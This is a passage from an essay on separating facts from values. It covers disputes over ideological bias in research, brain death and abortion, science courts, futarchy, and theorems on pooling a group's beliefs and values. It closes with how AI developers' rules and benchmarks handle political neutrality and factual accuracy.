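Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They object that the way Borjas and Breznau coded the researchers' disciplines effectively removed four teams, with 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis. When they put these teams back, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* adds that they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, the original and two close variants.

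Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was any coding error. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics have re-examined more than ten studies and never found one that held up, which makes them suspect that the critics are biased too. This argument is weak because someone who mostly checks doubtful studies will mostly find faults. Borjas and Breznau also ran 883 versions of their own analysis and found an effect in 88 per cent of them, using a lenient test of significance. It is hard to say who is right, because both sides ran many alternatives on the same data and got nearly opposite results after disagreeing about which alternatives were reasonable. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), writing about a separate dispute in *Reply to Auspurg*, noted that researchers often can't agree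 on which models are justified.

A commenter on the blog post raised a different difficulty. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. A finding that immigration increases that support would disappoint them, so we cannot tell which result a researcher would welcome just by knowing their view of immigration.

The claim that ideology influenced the results is therefore doubtful, especially since the gap was so small before the adjustments. But the results did vary widely. Competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data, and someone who wants a particular answer may have plenty of respectable ways to reach it. The effect of immigration on public opinion is still a question of fact rather than value. If political views do affect the estimates, they are a source of error, and the remedy is to have people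 with different views check one another's work. That may be hard to arrange, since Borjas and Breznau report in City Journal that half of the researchers wanted immigration laws relaxed and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones.

### Questions that are neither factual nor evaluative

In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead because they found that her whole brain had permanently stopped working. Her heart was still beating while a ventilator gave her air, and her family believed she was alive. They moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families reject brain death on religious grounds. She has two death certificates, and the New Jersey one gives June 2018 as her date of death.

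Some of that dispute was factual, because at least one neurologist later argued that parts of her brain had recovered. But even if everyone had agreed about what her brain, heart and lungs were doing, the doctors and the family could still have disagreed about whether she was dead, and no further test would have helped. They might also have shared the same values and agreed completely about how to treat the living and the dead. They would then have disagreed only about what death is, which might be the end of all brain function, the permanent loss of consciousness, or the end of breathing and circulation.

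Philosophers call a question conceptual if it concerns what a word or idea covers, and metaphysical if it concerns what something fundamentally is. The question of what death is may be both. Values can influence the answer, since a definition of death determines when surgeons may remove organs for transplant, and some people think we should choose the definition with that in mind. Others object that we need to know whether a patient is dead before we can know whether it is permissible to take her heart.

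Disputes about abortion contain similar questions. A fetus has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Embryologists can find out when its heart starts to beat and when its brain might be able to support pain, but they cannot discover in the same way whether an early embryo, which may still divide into twins, is already an individual. They also cannot discover in this way whether each of us is fundamentally a living organism, which began as an embryo, or a conscious mind, which began later. Two people could agree about all the biology and still answer these questions differently.

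Deciding whether a fetus is a person would not settle whether abortion is permissible. In 1971 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson granted, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person from conception, and argued that a woman may still refuse to let it use her body. In 1989 Don Marquis argued, without first deciding whether a fetus is a person, that most abortions are seriously wrong because they deprive the fetus of a future like ours. The moral status of a fetus is therefore partly a metaphysical question and partly a question of value, and people can disagree about either part.

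People who agree on the facts may therefore disagree about more than values. Two people who agree on all the relevant facts about abortion may both think that it is wrong to kill a person but disagree about what a person is. They can still reason about that question. Putnam compares moral claims with mathematical ones, which can be correct or incorrect even though, in his view, they do not describe objects. Anyone who follows the proof can see that there is no largest prime number, though no experiment shows it. Arguments about death and personhood are seldom so conclusive, but they can expose a contradiction or a consequence that someone is unwilling to accept.

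### A distinction without a dichotomy

Putnam thinks we should keep distinguishing facts from values, although the title of his book refers to a collapse. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he objects to turning the distinction into a dichotomy, a division that is supposed to sort every meaningful statement into one class or the other. Ordinary distinctions have a limited range, and Putnam writes that "we are not surprised if they do not always apply". For example, "robins have feathers" is a description and "you ought to apologise" is not, even if "he was cruel" does not fit neatly into either class.

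Dupré thinks that in matters people care about, fact and value are so closely mixed that trying to separate them is futile. His examples support the weaker conclusion that we cannot assume an everyday word such as "violent" or "rape" is purely factual. But he explains quite clearly which part of each example is a matter of counting and which part depends on a moral view, so separating them cannot be entirely futile.

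Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" also remains. Douglas (2021), in *The Rightful Place of Science*, argues that values pervade scientific work, but she accepts the gap and adds that it applies in both directions, since claims about what ought to be never adequately support a descriptive claim on their own. An expert's fear of cancer may affect how she classifies an ambiguous slide of rat tissue, but it is not evidence that the rat had a tumour.

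For a particular dispute, it is often enough to ask whether people with opposed values could agree on how to find the answer. Ruth and Daniel can agree on how to find out whether the prisoner was conscious when the staff pierced his arms, but they know of no comparable way to find out whether he deserved it.

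## Can a group pool its beliefs and its values separately?

Several people have wanted governments to divide questions as Ruth and Daniel could, with specialists or markets answering the factual ones and voters or their representatives supplying the values. Hammond and Adelman did this once, when Denver was choosing bullets for its police. More ambitious proposals called for permanent institutions that would work this way.

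### The science court

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for settling scientific disputes, and a presidential task force under him developed the idea in 1976. As Physics Today described the plan that year, a body making a policy decision would pay for the inquiry. Scientists on opposing sides would agree on the question and choose scientists from other fields as judges. The two sides would then list the facts they claimed, set aside the undisputed ones, and cross-examine each other's witnesses about the rest. The judges would report what they took the facts to be, but Kantrowitz insisted that they take great care not to recommend a policy.

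In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota proposed a science court for a dispute over a power line that two utilities wanted to build across 172 miles of the state. According to *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a 1978 news report in Physics Today, Perpich and the utilities wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to also consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go, and whether the utilities should be able to take land for it. They also wanted Perpich to be the judge. He refused, and the court never met.

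The physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed the protesters and concluded that health had never been their main concern. The farmers objected to losing their land without their consent, for a public need they doubted. They had talked about health partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, steered them towards it. If Casper and Wellstone were right, a finding that the line was safe would have changed few farmers' minds.

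The Department of Energy had more success with a similar procedure in 1977, when it compared eleven designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for faults, and a panel scored the results. Some critics changed their minds when the evidence was good. But the department had the power to impose the procedure, and the participants presumably all wanted a reactor that worked.

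Mazur tested one step of the process, getting hostile experts to state their factual claims in a form others could check. He refereed between Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who thought high-voltage lines in New York were dangerous, and four experts who did not. The two sides had been arguing since 1974 with almost no direct contact. Marino and Becker first claimed that the lines' fields "can cause biological effects", which nobody could refute. After the other experts objected, they claimed instead that people exposed to a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from other people in growth, blood pressure, reaction time and other measurable traits. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding when one of their opponents denied ever having said such effects were impossible.

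However, the experts who defended the lines refused to debate the revised claims before a science court. One feared that an untried court might "go wrong", and another feared that it would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. Mazur concluded that many such controversies are mainly about political goals. He still thought a verdict on the facts would be useful to members of the public who had not yet taken a side.

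Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, reports that nobody had yet convened a true science court. Banks concludes that one would help only with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, and would come too late once a controversy had reached the wider public.

### Assessing risks and managing them

A more modest division of labour, between risk assessment and risk management, lasted longer. In the early 1980s Congress wanted a firmer scientific basis for rules about saccharin, asbestos and other possible hazards. In response, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) defined risk assessment as estimating how much harm a substance does, and risk management as deciding what to do about it. An assessor asks whether a chemical causes cancer, how the danger grows with the dose, how much of the chemical people encounter,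 and what risk results. A manager then considers costs, politics and the alternatives.

The council knew that assessors would have to make judgments where the data were inconclusive, as with the doubtful slides of rat livers. It recommended that agencies adopt general guidelines for those judgments, with exceptions where the science justified them. An agency might count every doubtful slide as a tumour, whichever company made the chemical. This solves part of the problem of inductive risk well. The guideline still contains a value judgment, but people can see and debate it, and an official cannot quietly change it to reach a decision he prefers.

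The council did not want assessors and managers to work in isolation. In the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), Warner North, who had sat on the 1983 committee, stresses that it had called for a conceptual distinction between the two jobs, and adds that agencies had arguably gone too far in separating them. Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008) reports that a later committee kept the core of the 1983 model but wanted decision makers to set out the options under consideration from the start, so that assessors studied facts that could affect the choice. Critics of Nutt's drug rankings similarly said that legislators need to know what a change in the law would do.

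The Environmental Protection Agency still distinguishes the two jobs, but how well it keeps them apart depends partly on who employs the scientists. Graham (2026), in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, reports that in 2025 the agency replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the Office of the Administrator, who is the agency's political head.

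### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would take the factual questions away from officials. Under his proposed system, futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. Hanson says in *Futarchy* that the measure could start from national income and add things like health, leisure, inequality and the environment. If market prices clearly indicated that a proposal would increase welfare, it would become law.

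Suppose a government is considering a higher minimum wage. Traders buy and sell an asset that will pay more the higher national welfare is in ten years, but all trades are cancelled unless the wage rises. In a second market, all trades are cancelled if the wage rises. The prices are estimates of welfare with and without the higher wage, and the government compares them. Hanson trusts such prices because people who know little either stay out or lose their money. He points out that betting markets have predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts.

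The comparison can mislead if officials keep some discretion. If a mayor imposes curfews only when she has secret warnings of a riot, traders will rightly expect worse results in weeks with a curfew, even if curfews help.

No country has adopted futarchy, but some cryptocurrency organisations have. CoinDesk's *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as Adviser* (2025) describes how one of them, MetaDAO, used it to decide whether to hire Hanson. Traders bet on what the price of its digital token would be if it hired him and if it did not. They expected a higher price if MetaDAO hired him, so it did, for about $24,000 over two years. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (October 2026), from the cryptocurrency investment firm Galaxy, counts 22 such organisations that use markets to govern a total of $50.5 million.

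These trials test betting on beliefs much more than voting on values. People who own a token generally want its price to rise, so MetaDAO could use the price as its measure of success without much argument. A nation would have to decide how much lost income a year of life is worth before anyone could place a bet. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that even in online organisations, a few people may set the values built into a market, although the members approve the market in a routine vote.

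It is also hard to say where values stop and beliefs begin. Hanson suggests in *Futarchy Futurism* that a future government might tie its markets to widely shared long-term goals. A reader replied that people want to stop global warming only because they expect it to do harm, and whether it will is a question for the markets. The representatives could answer this objection by voting on the harms instead, but they would have to trace each goal back to something people want for its own sake, and they may not agree on what that is.

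### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

All these proposals assume that a group can pool its members' beliefs and values separately, then combine the two into a sensible decision. The usual theory of rational choice suggests a way to do this. It represents a person's beliefs as probabilities and their values as numbers called utilities. To find the expected utility of an option, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

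A group could do the same with probabilities and utilities of its own. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether any method of arriving at them could meet four conditions:

1. The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
2. The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
3. If all the members give an event the same probability, so does the group.
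4. The group never chooses an option when every member prefers some other available option.

They proved that only a dictatorial method could. The group has to adopt one member's probabilities, whatever the others believe.

A small example shows the source of the trouble. Anna and Ben are deciding whether their village should have a bypass. Anna wants more visitors and is 90 per cent sure the bypass will bring them. Ben wants fewer visitors and is 90 per cent sure it will keep them away. Each assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome they want and −1 to the opposite outcome. If the village builds nothing, each gets a utility of 0.1.

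| | Probability of more visitors | Utility if more | Utility if fewer | Expected utility of the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average of both | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anna's expected utility from the bypass is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and Ben's is the same. Each gets only 0.1 without it, so both would much rather have it. But if they average their probabilities and their utilities, the bypass is worth 0 to the group, which is less than 0.1, so the group rejects it even though both members want it.

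Unequal weights don't solve the problem. Let *a* be the weight of Anna's utilities and *b* the weight of her probabilities, with the rest going to Ben. The bypass is then worth

0.8 × (2*a* − 1) × (2*b* − 1)

to the group. This equals 0.8 only if both weights are 1, so that Anna decides everything, or both are 0, so that Ben does. With any other weights the group values the bypass at less than 0.8. We can then imagine a village that is already pleasant enough for the group to prefer no bypass, though not quite pleasant enough for Anna or Ben to agree. If both weights are 0.7, for example, the bypass is worth 0.128 to the group. That is enough to beat 0.1, but not to beat 0.2. Hylland and Zeckhauser's result is more general because it covers every method of combining probabilities, not just weighted averages.

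### Why the agreement is spurious

Anna and Ben agree about the bypass only because their opposed beliefs and opposed values cancel out. If they differed only in their beliefs or only in their values, one of them would oppose it. The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

There is a good reason not to be impressed by it. If the bypass brings more visitors, Anna gets 1 and Ben gets −1, and if it keeps them away the numbers are reversed. The average is 0 either way, and building nothing would have given them 0.1 each. Their neighbour can work this out without knowing anything about traffic. (Averaging assumes that a point on Anna's scale matters as much as a point on Ben's, which is itself a value judgment.)

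In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to not fighting, so fighting makes sense for him only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each thinks his own chance is that high, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that society should forbid it.

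They therefore weaken Hylland and Zeckhauser's fourth condition. Their version uses indifference instead of strict preference, and it applies only to options whose outcome probabilities all the members agree on. If every member is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. This condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to 1. A group can therefore pool its beliefs and its values separately without a dictator.

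A condition about options on which everyone's beliefs agree surprisingly also determines how to combine beliefs that differ, and part of the proof shows why. Suppose all the members think that an event, such as rain on Friday, has a probability of one half. They will be indifferent between a bet that gives a holiday if it rains and a bicycle if it does not, and a bet with the prizes swapped. The condition requires the group to be indifferent too. If the group prefers one prize to the other, it can be indifferent only if it also gives rain a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this reasoning to show that the group's probability for any event must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The theorem does not fix the weights, so without further conditions a group could give one member's opinions no weight.

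Metschl's *Agents in Discord* describes a different repair by the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi would have each member evaluate the options with everyone else's probabilities as well as their own. A preference is robust if the member keeps it whichever probabilities they use, and the group has to respect only the unanimous preferences that are robust. Anna's preference is not robust, because with Ben's probability she would expect −0.8 from the bypass and oppose it. Levi's test is close to asking people whether they would change sides if their opponents were right about the facts, which is how we found Ruth's and Daniel's thresholds.

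Metschl points out that the members may insist on their choice even after someone explains this to them. Anna knows that Ben expects fewer visitors, but she thinks he is wrong, and he thinks the same about her. Their average opinion favours doing nothing, but that is not much of an answer to either of them. They would have a strong case if the bypass affected nobody else and they were paying for it, since people are generally free to make bets that one of them will lose. They have a weaker case for spending the village's money on it, because the other villagers never agreed to the bet.

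Futarchy would give the same result as the average. If Anna and Ben's representatives defined welfare by giving Anna and Ben equal weight, no market forecast of visitor numbers could make the bypass look worthwhile, even though both would vote for it in a referendum.

### When the group learns something new

People can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) imagines a group whose members all think that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers said so and were telling the truth. Others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. The agreement is indirectly spurious, but Gilboa and colleagues' condition would still require the group to respect it.

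Dietrich reports that Mongin and Marcus Pivato made a similar objection in 2020, which they call complementary ignorance. Suppose two inspectors each think there is a 50 per cent chance that a bridge is safe. Each has found one crack and does not know that the other has found a different one. Their shared opinion is worth very little, because both would abandon it if they told each other what they had found.

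Averaging probabilities also causes trouble when new information arrives. Dietrich changes the duel so that one gentleman is cautious and fears death, while the other is reckless and does not mind it. There are now three possibilities, with these probabilities:

| | Cautious man is stronger | Reckless man is stronger | Reckless man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man's opinion | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
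| Reckless man's opinion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The cautious man wins the duel in the first case and loses it in the other two. With averaged utilities, the duel is worth 0.5 to the group if he wins and −2 if he loses, and not fighting is worth 0.

Both men now learn that the weapons are equal. If the group averages their opinions first and then rules out the last column, the chance that the cautious man wins becomes 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The duel is worth about 0.08, so the group favours it. But if each man first revises his own opinion, their estimates of that chance become 0.94 and 0.5, which average 0.72. The duel is worth about −0.19, so the group opposes it. The decision depends on whether the men pool their beliefs before or after they revise them.

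Dietrich avoids this by taking the ordinary average of utilities but the geometric average of probabilities. With two people of equal weight, we multiply their probabilities for each possibility, take the square root, and rescale the results so they add up to 1. The chance that the cautious man wins is then 0.80 in either order. Dietrich proves that only rules of this type let a group revise its beliefs properly, respond smoothly to changes in its members' opinions, and respect their unanimous indifference when they agree about every probability.

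The last requirement is very weak, since real people hardly ever agree about every probability. Geometric pooling has other drawbacks. If one person with any weight gives a possibility a probability of zero, so does the group, however likely everyone else thinks it is. The result can also depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If Anna and Ben split "more visitors" into "a few more" and "many more", the group's probability of getting more visitors at all may change. Ordinary averaging avoids this problem if Anna's and Ben's own probabilities stay the same. However, Dietrich thinks people often change their minds when someone points out finer distinctions. A committee that expects a lot of new evidence has reason to prefer the geometric method, while one that must decide once, from a rough list of possibilities, may do better with ordinary averaging.

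### Can we tell beliefs from values?

A group can pool its beliefs and values separately only if it can tell them apart. If Anna and Ben tell us what they believe and what they value, we may take their word for it. But economists usually infer beliefs and values from choices, and choices alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

Anna's choices depend on her probabilities multiplied by her utilities. We could therefore describe her differently, as someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of more visitors, but for whom everything matters nine times as much if they come. The bypass would be worth 1.8 to her with more visitors and −0.2 with fewer. Building nothing would be worth 0.18 and 0.02 respectively. Her expected utilities are still 0.8 and 0.1, and all her other choices between policies stay the same too. We can redescribe Ben in the same way, as someone for whom everything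 matters more if the visitors stay away.

On this description, Anna and Ben agree about the facts. Their average utility for the bypass is 0.8 whatever happens to the number of visitors, so the group builds it. Their choices are exactly the same as before, but their agreement is now genuine rather than spurious.

The new description is odd, but values do sometimes depend on how the world turns out, which economists call state-dependent utility. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann described a case to Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory Gilboa and colleagues use. A man's wife has an even chance of surviving an upcoming operation. He would rather bet that she will live than that she will die, because money would give him no pleasure without her. Savage's method assumes that a prize is worth the same in either case, so someone using it would wrongly conclude that the man thinks she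 will probably live.

Dietrich describes this assumption as unfalsifiable and mentions two opposite reactions. We might become more suspicious of unanimous choices, since any of them could hide opposed beliefs. Or we might decide that talk of beliefs behind the choices is meaningless, in which case no agreement is spurious and the group should respect every one. The second reaction seems excessive, because the man outside the operating theatre has an opinion about his wife's chances even if we cannot infer it from his bets.

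In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied the related problem of how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. A woman who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Their problem is to separate values from mistakes in reasoning, whereas Anna's is to separate values from beliefs, but in both cases more than one explanation fits the behaviour.

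Watching Anna respond to new evidence would not help us choose between the two descriptions. A traffic survey that doubled the odds of more visitors versus fewer would affect her choices in the same way under both, so we need another kind of information.

We could ask her how likely she thinks more visitors are, but she might exaggerate to win the argument. A small bet on the number of visitors would give her a reason to be honest. This works if she would value a few pounds equally whether or not more visitors came, which is more plausible than assuming the same about the whole future of the village. Large bets are less informative. A hotelier who expects to be ruined if visitors stay away might bet heavily on that outcome as insurance. If many traders did this, the prices in Hanson's markets would reflect what they wanted to insure against as well as what they expected.

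We could also ask Anna whether she would still want the bypass if she knew the chance of more visitors was exactly 50 per cent. If she now thinks it is 90 per cent, the bypass's value to her would fall from 0.8 to 0, and she would say no. If she already thinks it is 50 per cent but cares more about what happens when visitors come, she would say yes. Her answer would distinguish two descriptions of her that fit her votes equally well, although it is not a choice between real policies and she may be wrong about what she would do.

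## What are AI systems told to do with facts and values, and what do they do?

The science court and futarchy would give factual questions to one body and questions of value to another. A chatbot asked whether to keep the death penalty handles both, so its developers have to decide when it should report what the evidence supports and when it should describe what different people think.

One possible rule, which we can call the split policy, is that an AI system should follow the evidence on the factual part of a dispute and stay balanced only on the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for their own models, and the US government has principles for the models it buys. All three resemble the split policy, but none matches it exactly.

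### Anthropic's rule about consensus

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. On political topics, Anthropic wants people of all parties to be able to see Claude as fair. Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, and it should prefer neutral words to loaded ones. It should be accurate and thorough about politically sensitive facts, and try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

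The split policy sorts questions by whether they are factual or evaluative, while Askell and colleagues sort them by whether people agree on the answer. Under their rule, Claude should present several perspectives on an unsettled question of fact, such as whether executions deter murder, but need not do so on a settled question of value, such as whether slavery was wrong.

Claude can present several perspectives on deterrence without quite following the evidence. It could give one paragraph to the economists who found that each execution saves eighteen lives and another to those who found no effect. Every sentence might be true, yet a reader would conclude that there are two respectable estimates to choose from. But the National Research Council's committee thought the studies were no use for choosing between them.

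The rule also leaves open whose consensus counts. On questions of fact it presumably means specialists, since nobody would want Claude to treat the public's large overestimates of the number of immigrants as one perspective among several. But even specialists can agree on more than the evidence supports. Most of the leading criminologists in one survey said that executions do not deter, while the council's committee concluded that nobody knows, so Claude's answer would depend on which group it followed.

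Elsewhere in the document, Askell and colleagues compare ethics to open questions in physics and unsolved problems in mathematics. They want Claude to approach moral questions as rigorously and humbly as empirical ones, and to try to have "calibrated uncertainty" about them. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. A moral realist can make sense of calibration in ethics, because she thinks there are moral truths for a person's confidence to match. It is harder to see how an emotivist such as Stevenson could make sense of it. Askell and colleagues do not assume that realism is true, and they concede that their approach is not fully neutral between philosophical positions.

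Balance is only a default, and a company that builds a product on Claude can turn it off, for instance to give students one-sided arguments for debate practice. The document's examples of such defaults do not include factual accuracy, so in this respect Anthropic does treat accuracy and balance differently.

### OpenAI's rule about objectivity

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models behind ChatGPT. The company describes it in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". Among other things, OpenAI uses it to ask models to express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions.

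The main rule on contested questions is titled "Assume an objective point of view". Under the 2025 text, a model should answer a plain factual question plainly, even on a politically sensitive subject. Where there are several significant views, it should describe them fairly, give more attention to those with more evidence, and add detail when the disagreement comes from differing values. On most moral questions it should give context without taking a side, but it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

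OpenAI's guidance is closer to the split policy, because it distinguishes disagreements about evidence from disagreements about values. The exception for grave wrongs is sensible, but it has no clear boundary. Ruth thinks executing prisoners violates a fundamental human right, and many governments that have abolished the death penalty agree with her. Daniel thinks it is simply justice. OpenAI would have to take a side on part of their disagreement to decide whether the death penalty is a grave wrong like slavery or an ordinary political dispute.

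The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule on objectivity as "user-level", so a user can ask for something else. Another user-level rule is to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. The commentary lists a ban on helping with targeted manipulation of political views separately from the user-level rules.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. People often build such premises into questions about mixed disputes, such as "Why do liberals protect murderers when every execution saves eighteen lives?" A model that addresses only liberals' motives leaves the figure unchallenged.

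Models also do not always follow their developers' rules. When OpenAI announced an earlier rewrite of its rules in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said its models followed them much better than its best system from the previous May, but still had "significant room for growth".

### The US government's two principles

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from slanting their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers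 from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

The two principles seem to closely resemble the two halves of the split policy. But the order's account of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are partly factual. A model that accurately reports Baldus's results on race and death sentences in Georgia satisfies the first principle. If the user then asks whether those results are evidence of systemic racism, the answer depends on what caused the racial gap in sentencing and on what "systemic racism" means. The order does not explain whether a developer should treat "yes" as a finding or a dogma.

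In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers, including an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. Suppliers must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance sets no standard test of neutrality or passing score, so an agency that receives a complaint must largely judge for itself whether an answer was biased or merely unwelcome.

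### Can both sides approve of the same answer?

Researchers can test a model's neutrality without first deciding what neutrality requires by asking people who disagree about an issue what they think of the model's answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) excludes any answer if another could win more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. It defines the most neutral answer as the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

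The researchers picked twenty issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty, and found ten questions about each on Reddit. Some questions were neutral, and others came from people with strong views for or against. Five models answered every question in their usual way. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT 5.4 write three more answers to each question, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. That made 1,600 answers in all.

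The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (everyone strongly disapproved) to 1 (everyone strongly approved).

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
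| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People liked the balanced answer almost as much as one that took their own side. Each side's approval fell by only 0.06, which suggests that a company would not lose many users by offering balance. By the researchers' definition, the balanced answer was also the most neutral of the eight on twelve of the twenty issues.

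Some drops in approval were much larger than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that agreed with them. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14 per cent. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, and one wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

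Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives with their usual answers, and GPT had the widest gap. But the lean varied by issue. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the models did better with conservatives. Grok's average was nearly even because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. All the models won less approval on politically charged questions.

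A gap in approval does not show that an answer is biased. If the evidence on an issue supports what liberals believe, an accurate answer will please liberals more, and the same is true for conservatives. Telling bias from accuracy would require checking the facts in the answers, which this study was not designed to do. Stray and colleagues chose questions about policy, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

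That choice excludes purely factual disputes, but mixed disputes still involve factual claims. One participant liked Gemini's answer on the minimum wage because "It can hurt people as well", which is a claim about the policy's effects. Economists disagree about those effects, and the participant's approval does not show whether Gemini described them correctly. On the death penalty, a balanced answer might include the claim that executions deter murder for supporters and the claim that they do not for opponents. Neither claim has good evidence behind it, but both sides might approve of that answer and might be less pleased with the more accurate one, that nobody knows.

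Stray and colleagues are aware of this objection, but they expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards accuracy. Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment gives them some support, since students on both sides readily found real faults in the study they disliked. But people may also mark down true claims they dislike, and both sides may miss an error that suits them both. Stray and colleagues leave the question for future studies. They also reject the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide the facts most likely to do so.

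### A different standard for each kind of question

For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consulted experts instead of the public. They interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, and turned the answers into written standards. The experts concluded that whether an answer is neutral depends on what the user asked, so the standards begin by sorting questions into types, including factual, directed, loaded, normative and open-ended.

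Suppose four people ask a model about the death penalty. One asks how many people the United States executed in 2003, and the model should say 65. Another wants a speech in favour of abolition, and the model should write it. A third asks why abolitionists want murderers to walk free. The model should point out that most abolitionists want them in prison, but it should not go on to argue for abolition. The fourth asks whether the state should execute murderers, and only this question calls for a balance of moral views.

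This is the published test closest to the split policy, but it sorts whole questions, while a mixed dispute has facts and values within a single question. Someone who asks whether the death penalty is worth the money needs to know both what it costs and how much people value justice. Wilde and colleagues keep their full decision procedure private, so outsiders cannot check how it handles such cases.

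The benchmark has 3,135 questions, too many for experts to mark every model's answers, so the researchers trained AI judges to apply the standards. They first measured how well the experts agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then compared the AI judges' verdicts with the experts' final ones, using a score that combines how many of a judge's verdicts were right with how many cases it missed, where 1 is a perfect score.

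| Task | Agreement among experts | AI judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| If not, does it lean left or right? | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Is this factual claim true? | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Surprisingly, the experts agreed much more about neutrality than about facts, perhaps partly because they had a detailed procedure for judging neutrality. When they disagreed about a factual claim, they usually agreed about the evidence but differed over how strictly to read the claim. For example, they could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence was enough to support the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. This is Rudner's problem of inductive risk again. An AI system that follows the evidence will also need a standard of proof, and people will not always agree on it.

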